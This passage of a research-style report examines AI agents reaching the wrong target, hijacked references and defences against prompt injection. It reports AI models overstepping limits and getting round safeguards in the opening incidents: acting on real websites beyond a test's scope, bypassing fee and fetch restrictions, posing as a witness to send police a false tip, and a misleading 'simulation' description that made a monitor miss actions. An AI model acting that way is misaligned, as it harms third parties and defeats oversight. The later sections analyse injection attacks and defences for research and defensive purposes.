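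Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor would have caught the incident, and found that the false description made the monitor less likely to flag the model's actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of them when it could read the model's reasoning, because the references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. It flagged about half when it was given only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results.

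### Later incidents on real websites

Mythos 5 also acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the cause was not a failure to seal the network. Anthropic describes the actions as going beyond the test's intended scope, which makes the problem more one of permission than of mistaken identity.

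Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts further cases into four groups, in which Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a page-fetching tool's limits. None of the groups consists of cases where a model mistook one organisation for another of the same name. But Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, so outsiders can't rule out that confusion in any particular case.

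In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of these pages was on a public site for information about unsolved killings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model posed there as someone who might know about the case. Because the pages were selected at random, there was no other website it could have confused with this one. It took a wrong action on the right site, which is the reverse of a wrong-target error.

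## What separates a hijacked reference from a mistaken one?

If a user means Alex Chen and the agent writes to Alex Kumar, the agent has made a mistake. If a thief has replaced the address in Chen's contact record, the agent can pick the right record and still write to the wrong person. In that case it seems natural to say the thief has hijacked the reference. Asking "Which Alex?" would prevent the mistake but not the hijack, because the user would answer "Chen" and the agent would read the thief's address from Chen's record.

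Philosophers who write about names have had little reason to discuss hijacking, so this section extends two existing theories, descriptivism and the causal theory, to hijacked references and then adds a third account. The definitions, notation and verdicts on particular cases are this report's own. A usable account should count the thief's edit as a hijack and the choice of Kumar as a mistake. It should also allow for innocent changes, such as an administrator recording a new address for Chen.

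### Hijacking as a failure to fit

Descriptivism suggests the simplest account. Let D be the description that the user associates with the target, and let x be the thing the agent reaches. Then

the reference is hijacked if and only if x does not fit D.

Suppose the user thinks of Chen as the Alex on the launch team. The thief isn't on that team, so the thief's edit correctly counts as a hijack. The administrator's update to Chen's address doesn't, because the message still reaches someone on the team. But Kumar isn't on the team either, so the agent's mistake also counts as a hijack, although nobody has redirected anything. And if Chen left the team last month without the user knowing, even a message that reaches Chen counts as hijacked.

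A descriptivist could add that somebody must have caused the misfit on purpose. That would deal with the Kumar case, but not with an impostor who fits the description. Suppose an attacker takes over a publisher's account and replaces a package with a malicious one that does the same job. The new package fits the user's description, so the descriptivist would have to say that no hijack occurred. Schmidt, whom Kripke invented, fits the description of Gödel in the same way. An attacker has a motive to create a real case, and can often read the description before building something to match it.

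### Hijacking as a missing causal history

Now let o be the thing the user meant. A causal theory with no further conditions suggests that

the reference is hijacked if and only if no causal chain leads from o to the identifier the agent used.

The administrator's update passes this test, since Chen's new address is in the record because of Chen. The thief's edit also passes. The thief chose that record because it was Chen's, so Chen is part of the causal history of the address the agent found there. Testing the history of the thing the agent reached doesn't help either, because the thief created a mailbox and typed its address into the record, where the agent read it. That history is as complete as an honest address's. Even the choice of Kumar has a history that includes Chen, because the user typed "Alex" while thinking of Chen. That case is correctly classified as not a hijack, but only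 because almost nothing counts as a hijack under this account.

Bianchi (2020) points out in *Reference and Causal Chains* that every use of a name is at the end of many causal chains, which start from different objects. When Bianchi writes "Michael Devitt", one chain leads back to Devitt and another to Bianchi, who produced the words, but nobody would say that the name refers to Bianchi. Kripke noticed that if he taught other people his aardvark's name, "Napoleon", their use of it would have a causal connection with the emperor, "but not one of the required type". Devitt similarly wrote that a name designates whatever is causally linked to it "in an appropriate way". The bare account leaves out what makes a causal link appropriate or of the required type.

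Philosophers of action have worked on the same difficulty for decades under the name "deviant causal chains." Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man on the other end of the rope. The thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused what he desired, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. In another example, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. Davidson concluded that the causal chain must follow the right sort of route, and he thought it hopeless to specify which routes are right. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends this pessimism and notes that causal theories of reference, knowledge and perception have deviant chains too.

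Keil reviews several attempts to define the right route. One requires events to follow the agent's plan, but hardly anything happens exactly as planned, and most departures are harmless. Another leaves the definition to scientists, who might find that some mechanism malfunctions in the deviant cases. David Armstrong compared this to a computer that produces a result through a disorganised internal process. Keil replies that there is no natural boundary between normal and deviant chains, much as a medicine's side effects differ from its main effect only in that people don't want them. Armstrong's comparison is even less promising for the thief's edit, because the computer works perfectly and the contact database stores the thief's address by the same procedure as the administrator's.

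In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell is more hopeful about a purely causal answer, arguing that well-known deviant chains all violate the philosopher Stephen Yablo's requirement of proportionality. Roughly, a cause should include enough to produce its effect and nothing irrelevant to it. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, the proportional cause of its peck at a scarlet tile is that the tile is red, not that it is scarlet. McDonnell's examples come from action, perception and knowledge. Even if the requirement works for those, it is hard to see how it would show that the thief's edit makes the chain deviant, because the address the agent writes depends on the address in the record in the same way before and after.

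Keil himself answers that people can identify a deviant chain only afterwards. The gunman wasn't thinking of pigs when he fired, so his plan didn't exclude them, but once he knows what happened he can truthfully say, "I didn't mean to do it like that!" This resembles Evans's test of what a name's users would say if they knew the whole story. A user who learned about the thief would reject the thief's address, but would reject Kumar's address just as firmly, so the test can show that a reference went wrong but not whether anyone hijacked it.

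Some experimental evidence also suggests that causal influence is a poor guide to what a user has authorised. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, report that Ahad and colleagues compared 24 matched cases in which an agent took the same permitted action with the same effect. Only the source of a value that the action needed changed. Every time, the measure of causal influence moved towards the range that indicates an attack, and it moved further than when the researchers removed the authorisation itself. An agent that looks up an address because its user told it to will be influenced by what it finds.

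### The authorised chain

The third account keeps the causal chain and adds a question about who made each link. Write

p: a → b

for "p makes a lead to b", where p is a person or a system, a is a word or identifier, and b is the next identifier or the object itself. A chain from a request to an object is sound if every link in it meets two conditions:

- p has the right to make a lead to b;
- a still leads to the object it led to before, or p has changed the object openly, so that people who rely on a can find out.

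The first link for a new name has no earlier object to preserve, so only the right matters. Someone has hijacked a reference if the chain contains a link p: a → b such that

- the people entitled to decide had made a lead to an object o;
- because of the new link, a leads to a different object x;
- a itself looks the same as before;
- p had no right to make the link.

A reference is merely mistaken if it reaches something other than what the user meant and no link meets all four of these conditions.

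For the email to Chen, the chain might be

- agent: "Alex" → record 12
- administrator: record 12 → chen@firm.example
- mail server: chen@firm.example → Chen's mailbox

The thief replaces the middle link with

- thief: record 12 → chen@f1rm.example

Record 12 used to lead to Chen and now leads to the thief. This is a hijack because the record still has Chen's name on it and the thief had no right to edit it. If the agent had linked "Alex" to Kumar's record 31, the reference would have been mistaken, because the user had left that choice to the agent and nobody had altered either record. When the administrator enters Chen's new address, record 12 still leads to Chen and the chain stays sound. A chain can also be unsound without a hijack. For example, a company has the right to replace the model behind a product name, but the chain is unsound if the company doesn't make the change openly.

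Being able to make a link is different from having the right to make it. The thief may have used a stolen password, in which case the database accepted the edit as valid. An agent can also have the ability without the right. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message tells the agent to update Chen's address. If the agent obeys, it makes the link using write access that the company gave it. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a definition in which an attacker manipulates an agent with legitimate authority into using that authority for the attacker's goal.

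*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) explains why the agent's write access doesn't settle the matter. Authority should follow the request through its steps, and not include whatever else the program carrying out a step happens to be allowed to do. If Cᵢ is the authority available at step i, then

Cᵢ ⊆ Cᵢ₋₁,

so each step can pass on the authority it received or less, but never add any. The classic case is Norm Hardy's compiler, a program that had its own permission to write to a billing file. A user who had no such permission named that file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. In the email example, a request for a summary carried no right to edit contacts. The edit was therefore unauthorised even though the agent was able to make it.

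Logicians already have a way to write down such rights, which Louck and colleagues describe. "A controls s" means that if A says s, then s holds:

A controls s ≡ (A says s) ⊃ s.

The symbol ⊃ means "if … then". We can treat each link as a statement that a leads to b. The administrator controls what record 12 leads to, so whatever the administrator states about this is true. If the thief makes such a statement, it follows only that the thief made it.

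### The address in the meeting notes

In the thief's case the user was thinking of Chen. A harder case arises when the user has nobody in particular in mind. Suppose the user tells the agent, "Send the budget to the address in the meeting notes." The meeting's secretary had entered the auditor's address, but an intruder has since changed it. The honest link and the altered one are

- secretary: "the address in the notes" → audit@halden.example
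- intruder: "the address in the notes" → audit@halden-group.example

In both versions, the agent opens the file the user named, copies the address it finds there, and sends the budget. The intruder's address fits the user's description because it is the address in the notes, and it has an unbroken causal history. So neither of the first two accounts distinguishes the two versions.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, met this problem while building a system that compares an agent's actions with a plan based only on the user's words. The comparison works well when a value comes from the wrong place. In their main example, a hotel listing contains a planted flight code, "EVIL-123". The plan allows flight codes to come only from the flight search, where this code doesn't appear, so the system detects it. But when the user tells the agent to read a file and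 invite the person listed there, a run with an altered file uses the same tools in the same order and takes the name from the same source as a run with an unaltered file. Legitimate tasks with several lookups also depend on values the agent finds along the way, such as when it finds last month's invoice through the order history.

Wang and colleagues leave such cases out of their evaluation and argue that they are not violations of authorisation. The user chose to trust the file, so they attribute any harm to the user's trust in a corrupted source, not to an agent exceeding its instructions. That seems right about the agent, which did what it was told, but it doesn't follow that the reference was sound. By relying on the notes, the user let the secretary decide where the budget should go, but did not give that decision to just anyone who could get into the file. On the authorised-chain account,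 the intruder has hijacked the phrase "the address in the notes", and the only difference between the two versions is who had the right to write the entry.

If the secretary mistypes the auditor's address, the reference is mistaken. If a stranger with no right to edit the notes then corrects the typo, the link is unauthorised but not hijacked, because the entry now leads to the auditor the secretary meant.

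The case is less clear if the secretary enters a private address to steal the budget. If the secretary only had the right to record what the meeting decided, the new entry exceeds that right and hijacks the reference. If the user was content to let the secretary choose, the secretary has abused the user's trust without hijacking the reference. We can't use the account to decide between these until someone specifies how far the secretary's right extends.

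An intruder might also tamper with the rights themselves, for example by first adding their own name to the list of people who may edit the notes. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a similar case in entry CWE-673, in which a user alters the files that define who counts as a publisher on a website. A full account therefore has to trace each right back to somebody who could grant it. *Delegation Without Trust* requires the authority for every step to trace back to a human who granted it. The record of who did what also needs protection from editing. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that researchers seldom report whether anyone could have altered their agents' traces unnoticed.

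### Packages, customers, domains and firms

An invented package name referred to nothing before a stranger registered it. The registry's rules let anyone claim a free name, so the stranger had the right to link it to a package and didn't take it from anything else. The agent's reference was never sound, because the model made the name up, but nobody hijacked it. A stranger who registered the name as a trap has still attacked the user, but not by redirecting a name, and a rule against reassigning names would not have prevented the attack. The case is less clear for a name like "google-protobuf". If programmers already used it informally for a particular package, a stranger who registers it has arguably taken over a name that already referred to something.

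The case of two customers with the same name is simpler. In *Semantics and the Ambiguity of Proper Names*, Devitt argues that the causal theory is the most plausible solution to the problem that most names have more than one bearer. Each account number in the shop's database has its own history that leads back to one woman. If the agent opens the wrong account, it has made a mistake, because it followed the wrong one of two sound chains. The reference would be hijacked if the namesake had phoned the shop and posed as the other customer, since she would then have linked someone else's request to herself.

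Whether a reference is hijacked when its domain is sold depends on what the buyer does with the domain. In the earlier example, a casino buys the domain that a museum had used to name a painting. The casino has the right to decide what the domain leads to and changes it openly, so the old catalogue's reference is broken but not hijacked. If the buyer instead puts up a copy of the museum's site and sells fake tickets, the name "the museum" has been hijacked, because buying the domain doesn't give the buyer the right to decide what that name refers to. Similarly, the stranger who registered DentalAI's old account on Hugging Face was entitled to the account name under the site's rules, but not to present a different model as the one people had been using.

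A name can also change while the object stays the same, as when a firm called Northwind renames itself Southgate. Northwind has the right to announce that change, so an agent that relies on the announcement and sends Northwind's invoice to Southgate has followed a sound chain. A competitor could announce in almost the same words that it is Northwind's successor, but it has no right to link Northwind's name to itself.

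Louck and colleagues tested a false claim of this kind. They asked agents to add one of two competing software packages to a program. One package's description made a false claim about the other, for example that "poolwarden is the maintained successor to connreef" and that work on connreef had stopped. Across 72 such pairs, one agent chose the package with the false claim every time. Thirteen other agents chose it in 50.7% of decisions on average, with rates for individual models ranging from none to almost all. The user had not asked for connreef by name, so the claim changed the agent's choice, not what a name referred to. If the user had asked for connreef and the agent had installed poolwarden as its successor, that would have been a hijack.

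In Louck and colleagues' terms, the publisher of poolwarden lacks standing. A publisher may describe its own package but not declare that a competitor's package is frozen. One can check standing without knowing whether the claim is true, since a registry records who owns each package but not what its maintainers intend. A digital signature can't replace this check, because it shows who published a package, not what they are entitled to say about others. When the researchers attached a valid signature to the attacker's package, the agent still chose it in 69 of the 72 pairs, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. But checking standing doesn't stop publishers from lying about their own packages.

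The table compares the verdicts of the three accounts.

| Case | By description | By bare history | By authorised chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks Kumar instead of Chen | Hijacked | Not hijacked | Mistaken |
| Thief changes Chen's record | Hijacked | Not hijacked | Hijacked |
| Intruder changes the meeting notes | Not hijacked | Not hijacked | Hijacked |
| Stranger registers an invented package name | Not hijacked, if the package fits | No verdict, as no existing package was meant | Never sound, but not hijacked |
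| Agent opens the account of a customer's namesake | Not hijacked | Not hijacked | Mistaken |
| Casino buys the museum's domain | Hijacked | Not hijacked | Broken, but not hijacked |
| Buyer of the domain imitates the museum | Not hijacked, if the copy fits | Not hijacked | Hijacked |
| Firm announces its new name | Not hijacked | Not hijacked | Sound |
| Competitor claims to be the firm's successor | Not hijacked, if it does the same work | Not hijacked | Hijacked |

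### Incorrectly resolved names in security

MITRE's *CWE-706*, a category used by security engineers, comes close to the third account. It covers software that uses a name to reach a resource, where the name "resolves to a resource that is outside of the intended control sphere". MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a control sphere as a set of resources and behaviours accessible to one actor, or to a group of actors under the same security restrictions. For example, the intended control sphere for an application's guests may include read access to only the files in one folder. Because of the word "intended", the category concerns what ought to happen, as the authorised-chain account does. Kumar places the collisions between agents' display names in this category.

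CWE-706 is broader than hijacking in one respect and narrower in another. It is broader because it covers a guest who reaches a forbidden file by typing a path that climbs out of the permitted folder. The guest has left the intended sphere, but nobody has redirected a reference, since the path has always named that file. It is narrower because it doesn't cover hijacking that stays within the sphere. If a user may write to two colleagues and a third swaps their addresses as a prank, both references have been hijacked, but the agent still reaches only permitted mailboxes. Kumar similarly notes that when two agents are equally trusted with every task, sending a task to the wrong one may be only an error of correctness or availability.

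MITRE's *CWE-386*, listed as a special case of CWE-706, covers a fixed name that can lead to different objects over time. This is rebinding, and the definition of CWE-386 doesn't mention anyone's rights. A hijacked reference combines this change of object with a lack of entitlement like the one CWE-706 implies.

### Objections to the authorised chain

A causal theorist may object that the authorised-chain account depends on a norm, and it does. Causes and effects can explain how an address got into the notes, but not whether the person who put it there was entitled to. Deciding whether a car that has moved was stolen likewise requires knowing who owns it. The causal theory can explain what a name referred to before and after an edit, while the rules of an office or a registry determine whether the edit was a hijack. The authorised-chain account therefore explains one way of wronging the people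 who rely on a name, and doesn't compete with the causal theory as an explanation of reference.

Naming involved norms before computers, too. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, discussed acts people perform by speaking, such as betting, marrying and naming a ship. In a passage reprinted in *How to Do Things with Language*, he says that to name a ship, the speaker must be "the person appointed to name her". A passer-by who breaks a bottle on the bow and shouts a name doesn't thereby name the ship.

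But many names have no appointed namer. "Madagascar" came to refer to the island through mistakes by people who had no special right to change it, and nobody would call that a hijack. The definition excludes this case only because its first condition requires that people entitled to decide had bound the name, and nobody had that right. The account therefore suits contact records, registries and meeting notes much better than ordinary language. It also doesn't require malice. An intern who accidentally pastes a new address over Chen's has hijacked the reference by this definition, much as someone can trespass without knowing it. Anyone who finds that too harsh could add a condition about intent, but the agent's message would still go to the wrong address.

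A descriptivist may object that this is causal descriptivism again, since the account can be turned into a description such as "whatever lies at the end of a chain whose links all had authorised makers". Nozick raised a similar point with Kripke about any full theory of reference. But this description would be circular, because the authorised-chain account, like Kripke's picture, takes reference for granted when it requires each link to preserve the object that a name already leads to. Even if there were a non-circular description, the user would not need to have it in mind, because whether the intruder hijacked the address depends on who edited the notes, which the user may never have thought about.

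The remaining objection is that the speaker's intention is enough to explain these cases, without any mention of rights. Bianchi attributes a similar view to Donnellan, on which a use of a name refers to whatever the speaker had in mind, provided that having it in mind helps explain the use in an appropriate way. On this view, the agent should have written to Chen simply because the user had Chen in mind. But the user who relied on the meeting notes may never have heard of the auditor, and somebody could still hijack that reference. We also can't use the user's intention to distinguish the thief's edit from the choice of Kumar, since both frustrate it.

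The user's intention does matter at the start of the chain. The user decided to rely on the notes, and therefore on the person responsible for keeping them. If the user had said "use whatever address is in the file now, I don't care who put it there", the intruder's edit would not have been a hijack. In other work, Bianchi finds a tension between Kripke's chain of communication and attempts to explain reference through speakers' mental states, and criticises Devitt for mixing the two. The authorised-chain account also mixes them, but at different links. The user's intention determines whom the user relies on. After that, the reference depends on what those people did, whether or not the user knows about it.

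## Can software check where a reference came from?

To apply the authorised-chain account in full, a program would have to know who had the right to make each link between a user's words and an object. Researchers have so far built simpler systems, which check where the recipient, account or file in an agent's tool call came from before the agent acts. These systems are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent will read so that the agent serves them instead of the user.

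### Leaving the judgement to the model

A developer could instead rely on the model to notice when a target looks wrong. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *On Task, Off Track*. Most earlier tests planted instructions to do something unrelated to the user's request, such as changing a password during a payment task. Gong and colleagues also planted instructions that kept the user's task but changed one detail of the next action, such as its amount, date, object or recipient, or replaced the action with a closely related one. For example, if a user wants a recurring payment of 50, the altered action might be a payment of 51.

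The researchers ran seven models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in which agents handle simulated banking, email, travel, shopping and similar tasks. AgentDyn's tasks more often require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. At each point where an agent read planted text, they tried three instructions, written in advance and the same for every model. The table shows the percentage of these points at which at least one instruction worked.

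| Model | AgentDojo, unrelated action | AgentDojo, altered action | AgentDyn, unrelated action | AgentDyn, altered action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 16.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 35.3 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6 | 21.5 | 6.3 | 31.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 0.0 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 43.4 |
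| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 32.4 | 2.1 | 32.0 |

Even Meta-SecAlign, whose developers trained it to resist injection, followed far more of the altered actions than the unrelated ones. The scoring may explain part of the gap, since an altered action counted as soon as the agent made the call, while an unrelated one counted only if it changed the simulated environment. The models ran with little or no reasoning and without outside defences. Gong and colleagues give no separate figure for changed recipients, so the results don't show how often a model would write to the wrong person.

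Judging a target by how well it fits the request is a weak defense against altered payments. The attacker starts from the correct payment and changes as little as possible, so the altered one still fits nearly everything the user said.

### A plan that planted text can't change

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, takes most of this judgement away from the model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at three.

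1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but none of the messages, and writes a plan as a short program. The plan is to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message to that address.
2. Ordinary code runs the plan and fetches the messages, without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address for Bob.
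4. The code stores the address with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the code applies a rule to the tool call and the tags on its arguments, and either allows the call or refuses it.

Text planted in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads that text. It can still make the quarantined model return a stranger's address as Bob's, which gives a correct plan the wrong target. Only the rule in the last step can prevent this. A rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block the stranger's address, but it would also block Bob's real one, which came from the same channel.

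*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with and without such rules. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, and with them every attack failed. Two other attacks succeeded without the rules when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose what the agent did.

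*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. Later tests by other researchers gave lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The adaptation may account for some of that loss. CaMeL is also expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task, it used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an agent with no defence.

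The tags also have to stay attached to the data when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent summarised information about job applicants from a database agent and put the summary into a written instruction for a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, including text that an attacker had planted in the database, and sent the applicants' details to the attacker as well. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection and 0.2% of the time when each agent was protected separately. The rate fell to zero when the researchers sent untrusted values through a separate channel that kept their tags.

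### Different rules for different arguments

A single rule for a whole tool call is often too crude. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, therefore built PACT, which gives each argument a role, such as "target" or "content", and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. If the agent combines two values a and b, then

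trust in the result = the lower of trust in a and trust in b.

Rewriting an address from a web page therefore doesn't make it more trustworthy. On the three models Fan and colleagues considered strongest, PACT completed between 38.1% and 46.4% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, while their own version of CaMeL completed between 28.9% and 30.9%. Both blocked every attack. PACT's weak point was working out where values came from, as its automatic source labels were right only 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools.

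Software can also ask the agent for the source. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) have the agent report the source of every argument, then compare the reported pattern with patterns from earlier, legitimate runs. Their system blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. But an agent can be wrong about its sources, like Kripke's speaker who thinks he learned "Cicero" from Jones when he learned it from Smith. Sequeira and colleagues don't fully trust the reports, so they add two more checks, one of which compares sensitive values with a list of known ones.

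The right source for an argument also depends on what the user asked for. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, use a language model to set the rules for each request before the agent starts. This model, the router, sees the request and trusted facts about the user's account, but nothing an attacker could have written. For each sensitive argument, it can accept values from

- the request itself;
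- a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as emails from a particular sender;
- the user's own records, such as past orders.

When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks that each such value appears whole in a text from an accepted source. If the accepted texts contain only "li-chen@firm.example", the address "chen@firm.example" fails the check because it appears only as part of a longer address.

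With no defence, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks on AgentDyn, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL completed none of these tasks, probably because many require steps that nobody could plan from the request alone.

Ma and colleagues also describe a failure of a different defence, PFI. A user asked an agent to send access keys to Alice Miller and said her address was in the inbox. PFI hid the addresses in the inbox from the planning model, because outsiders could have written them. The model then made up a plausible address for Alice and sent the keys there. With ROPE, the agent could read the real address and use it.

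### SPILLWAY and typed fields

ROPE needs a capable model to read every request. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) avoids this by using the structure tools already give their results. A mail tool returns each message as a record with separate fields for the sender, recipients, subject and body, and the tool's code declares each field's type. The mail system fills in the sender field with an email address, while the body can hold any text.

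SPILLWAY collects the identities it finds in such typed fields into an index. It ignores subjects, bodies and descriptions, even when they clearly state an address. Only tools that read data can add to the index, so the agent can't make an address acceptable by first saving it somewhere. A search adds nothing to the index if its query used a value that came from tool output and wasn't in the user's request.

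When the agent proposes an action, SPILLWAY looks at each target that appears in tool output but not in the request. The lookup allows a target x if

x is in the index, and x does not also appear in free text.

A target the user typed doesn't need to be in the index. A separate check rejects any target that appears in neither the request nor a tool result, which should catch most addresses an agent made up.

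Suppose the user says, "Reply to Chen's message about the launch." The agent opens the message, and the mail tool returns "chen@firm.example" in the sender field. SPILLWAY adds the address to its index. When the agent proposes an email to that address, which the user never typed, the lookup allows it because the address is in the index and doesn't appear in the body of the message. No model has to judge whether Chen is a plausible recipient. If Chen's signature had included the address, this lookup would have refused it, and the reply would have needed approval by another route.

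Suppose Chen's message gives the printer's address as "orders@press.example", and the user asks the agent to send the launch plan to the printer Chen mentions. That address appears only in the message body, so it isn't in the index and the lookup rejects it. The lookup would reject an address planted by a stranger for the same reason.

A refused call can still go ahead. Fixed rules allow some targets that the user pointed to indirectly, such as the contact details of a person they named. If no rule applies, a second language model, the judge, may reconsider the call. It checks separately whether the request implies this recipient and whether the user asked for this action with this content. The call goes ahead only if both answers are yes, and a missing answer counts as no. The judge might well approve the email to the printer.

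SPILLWAY limits what the judge can approve. Before the agent reads a tool result, fixed rules remove passages that look like instructions to the agent, and the judge never considers a target that appears in the removed text. When Lim and colleagues tested the judge without this restriction, it approved a transfer to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. The judge also can't reverse a refusal to give a new member access to a workspace.

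If F is the set of calls that pass the fixed checks, and R is the set of refused calls that the judge is permitted to consider, then

F ⊆ calls allowed ⊆ F ∪ R.

A poor judge can therefore wrongly approve calls in R, but it can't approve anything outside it.

### Safety and completed tasks

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, using the benchmark's standard attack. They compared it with ROPE and with three defences that rely more on models during the task. MELON reruns the agent without the user's request to see which actions the planted text causes, DRIFT compares actions with a plan, and Progent has a model write a policy for the tools. The table gives average percentages, counting an attack as successful if it sent an action to a target the user never named.

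| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 41.7 | 30.5 |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2 | 47.4 | 0.0 |
| MELON | 52.6 | 31.4 | 9.4 |
| DRIFT | 46.0 | 45.3 | 1.6 |
| Progent | 43.7 | 37.1 | 3.1 |
| ROPE | 39.5 | 34.5 | 0.5 |

Under attack, agents completed more tasks with SPILLWAY than with no defence, because the filter removed much of the planted text before it could distract them. Without an attack, SPILLWAY lowered the completion rate by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, but the drop varied between groups of tasks. In the group set in the workplace chat program Slack, the rate fell from about 68% to 57%.

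The comparison in the table puts ROPE at a disadvantage, because ROPE's router was the same small model that ran the agent. Lim and colleagues also compared the systems on seven groups of tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 as ROPE's router, the model Ma and colleagues used. With that router, ROPE completed 46.8% of tasks under attack and let 1.5% of attacks through, while SPILLWAY completed 54.2% and let none through.

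SPILLWAY's filter has a rule for the wording of AgentDojo's standard attack, which makes its perfect score less impressive. However, the fixed checks still stopped every attack on one of the models when the researchers switched off the filter and the judge. Attacks from a program trained to write injections were harder to stop. They succeeded 56.8% of the time with no defence, 0.7% with ROPE and 0.6% with SPILLWAY, but agents using SPILLWAY completed only 26.3% of their tasks. Agents using DRIFT completed 42.8%, though 6.4% of the attacks succeeded.

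Nobody had optimised these attacks against SPILLWAY, so a determined attacker might do better. The study did not run CaMeL, and its agents ran on small or old models. Stronger models would probably complete more tasks, but the lookup would still make the same decision given the same call and tool results.

### Trusted fields and dishonest tools

SPILLWAY's lookup is reliable only if attackers can write nothing but free text. But anyone can send an email, which puts their real address in a typed field. Lim and colleagues tested this by sending the planted emails from the attacker's own address. SPILLWAY blocked every attack, but the test was easy, since only one of the 126 attacks worked even with no defence. In that attack, the lookup rejected the attacker's address only because the planted text repeated it.

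A thief who edits Chen's contact record would be even more likely to succeed. A contact tool would return the thief's address as Chen's, and SPILLWAY would add it to the index. ROPE would also accept the address if it counted the contact list among the user's own records. Ma and colleagues explicitly assume that the platform labels sources truthfully and that attackers can't alter trusted records. They prove that the agent's own permitted actions won't put untrusted values into those records, provided that the rules for writing to a field are at least as strict as the rules for using its value. The proof doesn't cover a thief who uses a stolen password to edit the records.

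A dishonest tool provider could put any address it liked into the sender field, and neither system claims to protect against this.

### The right recipient and the wrong action

Checking the source of a target doesn't show that the agent chose the right one. If the contact list contains both Alex Chen and Alex Kumar, both addresses come from a trusted source, so catching the ambiguity requires a separate check for a second match. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still steer an agent from one accepted value to another. When Gong and colleagues replaced a recipient, they used one that already appeared in the request or in earlier tool results. A source check might accept many of these replacements, though nobody has tested this.

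The content can be harmful even when the recipient is correct. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 standard attacks that succeeded against ROPE across their tests. In 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a link to a fraudulent site, to someone it was allowed to contact. In 23, the harm was in what the agent told the user, so there was no tool call to check. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be filled in from text an attacker could write.

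### Honest requests that depend on untrusted text

In one of ROPE's tests, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The agent found the bill and proposed the correct payment. But the account number appeared only in the bill, which ROPE treated as text that anyone could have written, so it refused the payment. It would have refused a forged account number for the same reason. Across ROPE's tests without attacks, agents failed 96 tasks in which ROPE had refused a call, and 83 of those failures were of this kind.

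CaMeL's developers had met the same problem in their original evaluation, where the benchmark counted two attacks as successful. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one was a false alarm raised when the agent quoted hotel reviews. In the other, the agent made a payment by following directions in a document, a kind of attack the developers had said CaMeL was not meant to stop. Four separately designed systems left similar cases unsolved, and *The LLMbda Calculus* concludes that this is a limit of tracking where information flows.

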